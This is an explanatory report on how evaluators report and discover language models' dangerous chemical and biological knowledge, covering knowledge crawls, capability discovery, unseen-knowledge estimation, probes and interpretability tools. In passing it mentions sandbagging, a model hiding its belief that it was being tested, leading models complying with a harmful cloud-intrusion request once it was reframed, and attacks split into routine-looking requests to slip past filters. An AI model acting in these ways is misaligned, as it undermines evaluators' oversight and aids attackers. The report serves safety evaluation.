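Readers can judge a low score only if they know how the evaluators obtained it. STREAM, the standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat behind the test, the test's construction and grading, how evaluators elicited the model's capabilities, the results, the comparison with people or other models, and the conclusion.

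To judge a low score, a reader needs to know, among other things, exactly which version of the model was tested. Anthropic writes at the start of its risk findings for Mythos 5.1 that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, then explains two pages later that several scores come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. A reader who saw only the first statement would misunderstand what the experts had tested.

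A model can fail by chance, so the number of attempts matters. If a model succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row (0.9⁸). Eight straight failures are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill that an attacker could try to use repeatedly.

Developers also need to explain any change to a published test. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. This format is easier than the one SecureBio recommends, which requires the model to pick every correct statement. When SecureBio ran the recommended version, o3 scored 44%, an improvement on o1's 35%.

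Without a human baseline, even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added expert scores from other publications, which put Gemini ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

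The three reports in that comparison left out a lot. For one biology test, OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part, but for another it met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The best reporting from all three companies combined met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part and 8 fully. Much of the missing information would have been easy to add, because one company had often published what another left out.

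None of the reports met the other seven criteria. For example, they lacked sample questions, a full account of the elicitation, and a description of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM did, and the three people who graded them had helped to write the standard. The graders invited the companies' safety teams to dispute the grades, and thought reporting was generally becoming more detailed.

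Anthropic still hasn't stated what would change its verdict, which is a problem. It now publishes a bar for each of its automated tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed the bar on both tests related to CB-2, yet Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. This is consistent, because Anthropic regards the tests as necessary but not sufficient, but readers still don't know what result would have been sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the later model Claude Mythos 5.2 had also not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

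Whether a model passes a test can depend on how the threshold is chosen. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a test from Dyno Therapeutics in which a model predicts whether variants of a viral shell will assemble. Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's, which is the performance of a public protein model used in a simple way. On OpenAI's version of the test, that public model scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528. The two versions give models different data and measure success differently, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, the two companies could reach opposite conclusions about models of similar ability.

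STREAM's summary checklist has no separate item for contamination or sandbagging. A developer that reports not finding a capability should therefore also state how it kept the answers out of the training data and whether it trained the model on demonstrations of the task. Where these details could help an attacker or a competitor, the STREAM comparison recommends that developers publish what they can and show the rest to an independent reviewer, who would publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

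## How can everything a model knows be listed?

Even a well-reported test covers only the dangers its designers thought to ask about. The questions in WMDP, for example, came from threat models that experts had already written. If a model has a dangerous ability that no expert planned for, such a test will not detect it. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this availability bias, a term from psychology for judging by the examples that come to mind most easily. The alternative is open-ended listing, in which the model's answers determine the next question.

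Asking a model what it knows doesn't work well. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, and it replied that it didn't "know" any. It also said it would know more men than women, and more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones. The researchers compared these answers with a list of about 100 million statements drawn from GPT-4.1. The list included 1.2 million people, with slightly more women than men among those with a listed gender, and about three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones.

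### Crawling from fact to fact

That list came from GPTKB, a method that works like a web crawler following links from page to page. Hu and colleagues started the crawl from a single seed entity, Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for everything it knew about Bush as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject and 5 or 10 for a less popular one, because without guidance the model gave a similar number for every subject. The prompt also included an instruction to return an empty list if the model didn't know the subject.

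The model then picked out the named entities among the objects, such as MIT and Bush's birthplace. Each new entity became the subject of another request, which produced more entities. Dates and descriptive phrases stayed in the list but prompted no new requests. Early crawls without a good filter had drifted into translations and other linguistic trivia. This crawl reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three, and Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten.

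The raw list contained many duplicates, since the model might write the same relation as "instanceOf", "isA" or "InstanceOf". Software measured how similar the relation names were and merged each name into its closest match among the more common ones, provided the similarity exceeded a threshold:

threshold = 1.4 × log f / log f_max, kept between 0.75 and 0.95.

Here f is how often the relation occurs, and f_max is the same count for the most common relation. If f_max is 3.1 million, relations that occur at most 3,000 times need a similarity of only 0.75 to be merged, while those that occur more than about 25,000 times need 0.95. Merging reduced 788,000 relation names to 567,000. The software compared entries for people only if they had the same birth date, and merged two if their names were similar and at least 30% of their triples were identical. These rules tidy a general list, but they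 merge rare relations most readily, so an evaluator looking for unusual knowledge might prefer to keep those relations separate.

The same research group has since crawled two larger models: GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), and GPT-5.1 for version 2.0 in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). For all three crawls, an automatic judge checked about 1,000 random triples against web search results.

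| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Judged true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Judged plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Judged false or implausible | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |

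The number of triples is a poor measure of how much a model knows, because it depends heavily on when the researchers stopped the crawl. The accuracy figures are not fully comparable either, because the judge for version 2.0 saw a short description of each entity, which made the triples easier to interpret. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, report that only 80% of the triples counted as true without the descriptions. By that measure, the improvement over GPT-4.1 is much smaller than in the table. People who checked 200 triples with the descriptions judged 94.5% of them true.

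### Version 2.0 and lists on a single topic

The two earlier crawls identified entities by little more than their names. Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film shared an entry, while "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" had separate entries. Merging entries after the crawl can remove duplicates but can't separate two things that share an entry. Version 2.0 therefore determines during the crawl which entity each name refers to, and gives each entity an identification number, a description and a list of alternative names.

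When a name comes up, software finds the five existing entries with the most similar names and gives them to a model, along with the triple in which the name appeared. If the triple is (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), the city doesn't fit, so the model declares a new entity and writes a description of the film. It then compares this description with other entries of the same name. This check helps with names like "Faculty of Law", which belongs to 309 separate entries. Later requests include the description so that the model gives facts about the film instead of the city.

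Merging duplicates reduced about 2.3 million names from the crawl of GPT-5.1 to 1.6 million entities. It cut the list of Eurozone members from 365 to 30, though only 21 countries belong to the Eurozone. People checked 100 cases in which the software had treated two different names as the same thing, and found that 9 were wrong. For a safety evaluator, a false merge is worse than a duplicate because it removes an entry from the list. Version 2.0's website shows which candidates the model considered before each merge, so users can at least trace such mistakes.

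Crawling everything a model knows is expensive, and an evaluator may care about only one subject. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a web tool that confines the crawl to a topic. The user chooses the model, topic, seed and language, and can limit the number of entities and steps, the time and the cost. The user can watch the list grow and pause or stop the crawl. One example crawl, about San Francisco, used GPT-6-Luna on a $30 budget. The largest crawl, about Germany, used the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B and finished on its own after 6.3 days, with 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples.

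Merging was less reliable in these smaller crawls, which mostly used open-weight models. In a hand-checked sample, 78% of merges were correct (95% confidence interval 66% to 89%). Gemma produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco when prompted in Spanish but only 51,200 when prompted in English. Giordano and colleagues therefore treat any such list as a lower bound on the model's knowledge.

All the published examples cover harmless topics. But the tool also works with models run locally, so a developer could crawl a sensitive branch of biology and keep the answers on its own computers.

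### Does the crawl end, and do repeated runs agree?

A list can't be complete if the crawl never ends. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether crawls end on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German shares. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten runs on each topic finished, as did twenty more Babylon runs with different seeds or more randomness in the model's answers. A Babylon run took about three hours and found roughly 1,700 entities.

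Changing the language or the model was more likely to keep a run from finishing. Of the runs in ten languages, those in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours. In Italian, the model kept listing slight variations on earlier entities, such as the government of Elam and then the government of Elam during the Babylonian period. Two of five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, finished within about an hour. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples, most of them invented, by the time the researchers stopped it, compared with about 12,000 for GPT-4.1-mini. Llama 4 Scout also listed Iraq's central bank, which opened in 1947. A very long list may therefore mean that a model is making things up.

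Whether a crawl finishes also seems to depend on details of the setup. Giordano and colleagues' crawl of the Babylon topic with gpt-oss-120b in GPTKB Studio hit a six-hour limit, although the same model had finished in about an hour in the earlier tests.

The general crawls of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 both stopped after ten steps, before they had finished. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that a crawl should exhaust a topic within about 20 steps of reaching it, as happened with Babylon. By that rule, the general crawls can't be relied on to have covered any topic completely, though the crawl of the DAX topic needed only eight steps.

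Repeated runs produced lists of similar size, but the contents varied more. On average, two Babylon runs shared a third of their combined entities, or about half of each list if the lists were equally long. When the comparison allowed for differences in wording, 58% of entities had a close match in the other run. Overlap was much higher for well-known entities than for those missing from Wikidata, a large public database. This is discouraging for safety evaluators, since dangerous knowledge may well be obscure.

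Giordano and Razniewski made the lists more stable by keeping only what several runs had in common. An evaluator looking for dangers would probably want to keep everything that appeared in any run instead, then check the doubtful entries. Combining models wouldn't solve the problem, because each model's list reflects what that model brings up. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has models write encyclopedias from memory, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and Llama-70B covered largely different entities on the same topics, with only 17% to 22% of their combined entities matching on average.

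### Listing tasks instead of facts

A crawl collects facts, but many of the abilities that worry evaluators are skills. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) instead uses one model, the scientist, to invent tasks and another, the subject, to attempt them. The same model can play both roles.

The process starts with a collection of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a random sample of the collection and proposes a new kind of task, written as a short program with instructions and a way to score the answer. The scientist checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar ones in the collection and drops it if it isn't interestingly new. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Code scores answers that are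 clearly right or wrong, and a model judges the rest. Tasks that the subject consistently solves count as discovered capabilities, and those it consistently fails count as failure modes. Finally, software groups similar tasks, and the scientist writes a report on each group.

With GPT-4o in both parts, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. The tasks included programming, legal interpretation and puzzles. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About 20% of new proposals were still passing the novelty check at the end, so the collection was far from complete.

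Lu and colleagues asked people to review the tasks and the automatic judge's scores. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Compared with human scores, the judge's scores reached an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of passed answers that were right with the share of right answers that were passed. A judge that passed every answer would also get 0.86 if people accepted three-quarters of them, so the result is less impressive if most answers were right. The automatic judge was slightly too lenient, and agreed with people least on very difficult tasks. Dangerous capabilities are likely to involve such tasks, so experts would need to review its scores there.

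The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist. As the scientist for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, and many of the tasks combined distant subjects. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists. For dangerous subjects, the scientist would probably have to be a helpful-only model, since one with safety training might avoid proposing the tasks that evaluators most need. The experiments also left out long tasks that use tools, which matter a great deal in cybersecurity.

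### Sorting the results into a taxonomy

A list of a thousand tasks or a million entities is too long to read. Sorting it into a taxonomy, a system of categories and subcategories, makes it easier to survey and shows which subjects have few or no entries. Experts can design a taxonomy in advance from what they know about a threat, as WMDP's question writers did when they set out the stages of an attack. Any stage without questions is then an obvious gap. But experts can leave out a category that nobody has thought of.

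Models can build taxonomies from the entries themselves. In GPTKB, the model first drafts a few broad categories. It then places each type of entity found in the crawl, from the most general to the most specific, under the narrowest category that fits, adding new categories where necessary. For the GPT-4o-mini crawl, another model judged 64% of the links between categories and subcategories correct. Automated Capability Discovery groups similar tasks into categories, which can also be used to compare models by subject. When Llama3-8B attempted the tasks designed for GPT-4o, it was much worse than GPT-4o at problems with many steps but came closer to it in imaginative writing.

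A taxonomy can also reveal a weakness in the list. GPT-4.1 proposed science, technology, engineering and mathematics as main categories alongside the humanities and the arts. When Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 random entities from the crawl of GPT-4.1, 60.0% fell under the humanities and 23.8% under the arts, but only 0.2% fell under science and none under mathematics or health. They conclude that the model organizes knowledge differently from how it holds it.

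The crawling method probably explains at least part of the mismatch. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a broad exam that includes a good deal of science, so it can't be nearly ignorant of the subject. But the crawl follows named entities, which are more often people, films and companies than chemical processes or laboratory methods. This would make it a particularly poor way to look for dangerous scientific knowledge unless someone restricted it to the right topic.

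### Why is there no public catalogue of dangers?

No developer appears to have published a catalogue of the dangerous things one of its models knows. One obvious reason is that the catalogue would save attackers the work of finding out which ideas are worth pursuing, even after the developer had fixed or withdrawn the model. WMDP raised the same problem on a smaller scale, and its public version omits the most hazardous questions. An open-ended list is harder to make safe, because nobody knows what it will contain until the model has produced it.

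Unknown threats are also hard to look up. GPTKB queries the model about an entity only after the name has appeared in an earlier answer, and a threat that nobody has described has no name, even if the model knows every fact needed to work it out. Searching a finished list has the same limitation. Ghosh and colleagues looked for sensitive information in the GPT-4.1 list by searching for relations in categories chosen beforehand, such as religion, finances and military matters. They found few military relations, all with public information. But the search could find only the kinds of sensitive information they had thought of, which brings back the bias the crawl was supposed to avoid.

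Even a complete list of facts would leave out skills. Hu and colleagues point out that their count covers only encyclopedic knowledge and that models also have procedural knowledge. A triple that names a flaw in a browser, for example, is no evidence that the model can exploit it.

Refusals could create further gaps. In the GPT-4o-mini crawl, half of the 5.8 million requests came back empty. Many probably concerned things that don't exist or that the model didn't know, but a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen could also return an empty list. A developer crawling a dangerous subject would need a helpful-only version of the model to tell these cases apart.

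Giordano and colleagues cite a proposal that developers release such lists with their models as standard audit documents. For dangerous subjects, a developer could keep the entries private and publish only how many there are in each category, though even a category name might reveal sensitive information.

OpenAI tried a different kind of open-ended search in a pilot where two pandemic experts questioned GPT-6.2 Astra without a fixed set of questions. They were looking for sensitive, non-public information about existing biological threats as well as new ones, according to the passage of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Turner reproduces. They used a "railfree" version of the model, which SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains has neither the model's own biological safeguards nor the external ones.

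The two experts could recognize a dangerous idea that was on nobody's list, which an automatic judge might miss, but they could read only a tiny fraction of what a crawl collects. They worked in a secure environment and shared the details with nobody outside the testing group. OpenAI published only the overall verdict that the model was weak at inventing threats, because specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas.

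On SecureBio's fixed biology benchmarks, however, the same model was still highly capable, though without a clear jump over earlier models. This is compatible with the experts' verdict, since a model can answer difficult questions well and still be poor at thinking of new threats. It is also unclear from the published verdict how much sensitive information about existing threats the experts got from the model.

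## How much do such lists miss?

A list of what a model knows will always have gaps, but the answers used to build it can help estimate their size. If most items keep coming up, the list is probably nearly complete, but if many have come up only once, many more probably haven't come up at all. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species they have yet to find, and statisticians used it in 1976 to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models with a method called KnowSum.

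### Counting the items that come up once

KnowSum gives a model the same request many times, such as naming 20 mathematical theorems. Software checks the answers against outside sources, discards any it can't confirm, and groups different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras". It then counts how many items came up once, twice and so on.

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers containing 550 different items. Of these items, 300 come up once, 120 twice, 60 three times and 70 four times. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next answer is new at 300/1,000, or about 0.30. The reasoning is that 300 of the 1,000 answers match none of the other 999, and the next answer is almost as likely to match none of the 1,000 before it. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact form of this rule, which holds on average when the answers are independent.

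Estimating how many new items another 1,000 answers would add takes all four counts:

new items ≈ 300 − 120 + 60 − 70 = 170.

The alternating signs come from the probability of missing an item in the first batch and finding it in the second. If an item comes up λ times per 1,000 answers on average, that probability is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …).

Apart from the signs, the terms on the right are the probabilities that the item comes up exactly once, twice and three times in the first batch. Adding the terms, with their signs, over all items gives the expected number of items seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on.

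For a second batch t times as large as the first, the formula multiplies the four counts by t, t², t³ and t⁴. With 2,000 more answers, t is 2 and the estimate becomes 600 − 480 + 480 − 1,120, or −520 new items, which is impossible. The multipliers grow so quickly that chance variation in the later counts overwhelms everything else. KnowSum therefore smooths the estimate by shrinking each term, the later ones most:

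new items ≈ w₁ × t × n₁ − w₂ × t² × n₂ + w₃ × t³ × n₃ − …

Here n₁ is the number of items seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on, and k is the number of these counts used. The weight w₁ is the probability of at least one head in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1), and w₂ is the probability of at least two. With the four counts in the example, the smoothed estimate is about 325 new items in 2,000 more answers.

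Li and colleagues asked nine models for theorems 30,000 times each and for diseases 3,000 times each, then extrapolated to 100 times as many further answers. They report that models typically expressed 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. Only 14 of the 36 estimates for theorems and diseases fall within that range, and 21 are higher. In a test of biomedical question answering, all nine models were between 10% and 15%.

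| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

KnowSum estimates how many items a model would eventually name in response to a particular request. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, which fits the belief that the newer model has more knowledge. Other totals are hard to accept as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated total was less than a sixth of the total for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, although Claude almost certainly has knowledge of more theorems. It probably repeated the same famous theorems more often. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and more random sampling both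 raised the estimates. The estimates leave out anything the model would never name in response to the request, including anything it refuses to discuss.

The long extrapolation is also uncertain. When the team hid part of the data and predicted it from the rest, the estimates were accurate, but these checks only went up to three times the observed sample. The published theorem totals use 600,000 answers to predict what 60 million more would contain. Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 partly because the estimates level off at around 80, but the smoothed formula levels off whatever the counts are. In the invented example, it never predicts more than about 650 new items, even if the model could go on naming new ones forever.

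KnowSum would be even harder to apply to dangerous subjects, because it uses databases of known theorems and diseases to remove false answers, and no such database exists for threats that nobody has described. If evaluators left false answers in, a model that invented a different one each time would appear to have a vast amount of unseen knowledge. Evaluators also couldn't simply apply the formula to a GPTKB crawl, because the crawl follows links between entities instead of repeating one request. Li and colleagues also point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

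### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Repeated sampling may miss some facts however long it continues. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model can recognize but hardly ever produces. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones:

K = right–wrong pairs in the correct order / all right–wrong pairs.

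The ranking needs a score for each answer. An external score uses the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. The team trained its probes on separate questions so that the probes couldn't memorize the test answers.

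One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gekhman and colleagues show how Gemma 2 9B scored two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The probability of producing each answer ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs, with BMW far ahead. The probability of replying "True" got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

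The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In all three models, the probe beat the best external score on every kind of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. An increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% gap, so the figure doesn't mean that 40% of the models' knowledge was hidden. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

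For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples. Excluding questions where the model had given the right answer in other words lowered the share to 7.2%. KnowSum would have little chance of counting right answers that the model never produced.

Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap using three external scores and one wording of each question, so a better prompt might narrow it and a better probe might widen it. The probe is also of limited use for making a list, because it can only score answers that someone supplies. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers alone, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the missing right answers themselves.

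All three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, without looking inside them. The test used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where the band Oasis first performed. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing name after reading the passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact if it can also answer four questions without the passage, two about where Oasis first performed and two about which band first performed at that club.

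The best models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that apparently hidden knowledge may just need the right context. This helps explain the result of *Inside-Out*, but the problem is just as serious for someone making a list.

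Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. An open-ended list would therefore tend to miss obscure facts that the model has stored. The test for encoding can find these facts, but evaluators need the original passage to run it, so they must already know what to look for. Wikipedia facts are also fairly prominent, so the 95% to 98% figure may not hold for specialist laboratory knowledge.

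### Does a familiar chemical mean dangerous knowledge?

Evaluators can also measure how expected a piece of text is to a model, without asking any questions. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, to which the model assigns the probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

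*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* applied this measure to 2,000 chemicals in twelve open-weight models. Half were toxic according to GHS08, the international "Health Hazard" symbol. Every model assigned lower average perplexity to the structures of the toxic chemicals. The paper describes this as a vulnerability built into the models' core knowledge, but adds that it may come from patterns in the training data.

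Frequent mention is a more likely explanation than special knowledge of danger. People write safety sheets, regulations and medical studies about toxic chemicals, while many harmless compounds appear in few texts besides catalogues. GHS08 also covers long-term risks such as cancer, so it applies to common industrial chemicals like benzene. Other researchers use low perplexity as a sign that a model has seen a text before. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used it to check whether test questions had leaked into training data. According to the same paper, perplexity isn't comparable across model families, so although the twelve models in the chemical audit all show a difference in the same direction, they can't be ranked by how much they know.

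A fairer test would match each toxic compound with a harmless one that appears about as often in the training text and has a similarly long and complex structure. If the difference disappeared, familiarity would explain it. If it remained, evaluators would still have to find out whether the model knew what the compound does, since it could recognize the structure without knowing that. *Exposing Critical Safety Failures* tested LLaMA models on screening compounds for toxicity and reported critical failures. Neither this test nor a perplexity comparison measures whether a model could help someone make or use a poison, so the perplexity result is weak evidence of dangerous capability.

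### Concepts found inside a model

Perplexity and probes both require a list of things to test. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have built tools that look for concepts without such a list. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of *features*, which are directions in a model's internal state, and rebuilds each state from a small number of them. Researchers or another model then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and label the feature, for example as "immunology". In principle, the dictionary could list the model's concepts, including some nobody thought to look for.

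These dictionaries have large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a feature in a 34-million-feature dictionary built for the model. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found several reasons for caution. A model can spread one concept over several features or fold it into a more specialized one, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent. The results also depend on the autoencoder's settings. In an artificial test with 128 known features, one common design recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody has a true list of a real language model's features to check against. Some measures of how understandable features are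 gave similar scores for trained models and models with random parameters.

Counting features doesn't give the number of concepts either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that a larger dictionary may replace a feature for punctuation with separate ones for commas, periods and question marks. The dictionary then grows without covering anything new. Two dictionaries trained on the same data may also not match, according to a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026).

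In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a tool that describes a language model's internal states in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of the model turns an internal state into a description, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. During safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool also helped explain why an early version answered some English prompts in Russian, which the researchers traced to faulty training data.

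In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether such descriptions reveal knowledge that a model can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, pieces of writing and asked for a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from descriptions of its own internal states than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions may add less for stronger models on these questions.

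The descriptions aren't yet fully reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often get the general theme right but invent details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that ordinary training doesn't reduce the rate of these false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced it with a short extra stage that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, but longer use of this method made the descriptions vague. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that descriptions from tools of this kind often reflect the tool's own knowledge rather than that of the model under study. A model could therefore appear to have dangerous knowledge that it lacks.

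Even accurate descriptions would cover only what a model represents while it processes a particular text, so they would miss knowledge that the text doesn't activate. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. It is more useful for investigating a suspicious answer than for listing everything a model could say.

### What does it mean for a model to know something?

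These methods disagree partly because they use different standards for counting a fact as known. Petroni's early tests required only that a model fill in a blank correctly. KnowSum counts names that the model produces, *Inside-Out* counts correct rankings, and Calderon and colleagues require right answers to several versions of a question.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared such tests with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. One of the strictest requires a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes. Llama-3-8B failed this test on the claim that platypuses are mammals, because it agreed with the claim but also answered that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. The model passed under a more practical definition, which requires only that a belief usually leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. Other definitions require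 a justification for the belief, or that the model reached it by aiming at the truth, which is difficult to test.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups accepted that a language model could know things in theory. The respondents also preferred different definitions of knowledge, so some of the disagreement was about what "know" means rather than about the models.

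A safety evaluator can ask what a particular attacker could get from a model without settling whether the model has knowledge in the philosophers' sense. A model's contradictory beliefs about a subject offer little protection if it still answers the attacker's question correctly. An answer that appears once in a thousand samples is useful mainly to someone who can check it. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, attackers can train their own probes, which may help someone with a short list of candidate answers identify the right one even if the model never produces it.

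## How is dangerous knowledge separated from harmless and useful knowledge?

Once evaluators have some idea of what a model knows, developers have to decide which parts are dangerous enough to remove or restrict. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Methods for making vaccines can also help someone produce a dangerous virus. Predicting how a pathogen will evolve helps health agencies prepare, but it could also reveal weaknesses in human immunity. Both examples come from SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a benchmark that sorts biology questions by danger.

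Sorting knowledge fact by fact may not work. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), nobody can identify in advance a few data points to remove so that an AI can no longer predict that a virus will become more virulent but can still predict that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. The main option is to leave out large amounts of data, which also loses some of the benefits.

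Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into small requests that each look routine. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites GTG-1002, a real attack in which minor requests added up to a serious capability. A filter that assesses each request separately can miss such an attack, however accurate it is.

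The danger also depends on how much of the work the model does. In one of Linder and colleagues' examples, a model contributes almost nothing to an attack if a user asks it to check a program for syntax errors. It contributes a little if asked to find common security flaws, and much more if asked to write code that exploits them. If the user also asks it to find vulnerable computers online and attack them, the model does nearly all the work.

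The same request can come from a defender or a criminal. Linder and colleagues describe a request to find password files in cloud storage, copy them and erase the logs. Three leading models refused it with one introduction and complied with another, although the actions were identical. The researchers therefore ignore the stated purpose and grade the technical content. A user's history doesn't always reveal their intent either. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances pathogens to study them. Bettelheim and Owens reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledged the intent behind such work is hard to determine.

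### BioTIER's three tiers

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 biology prompts into three tiers, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

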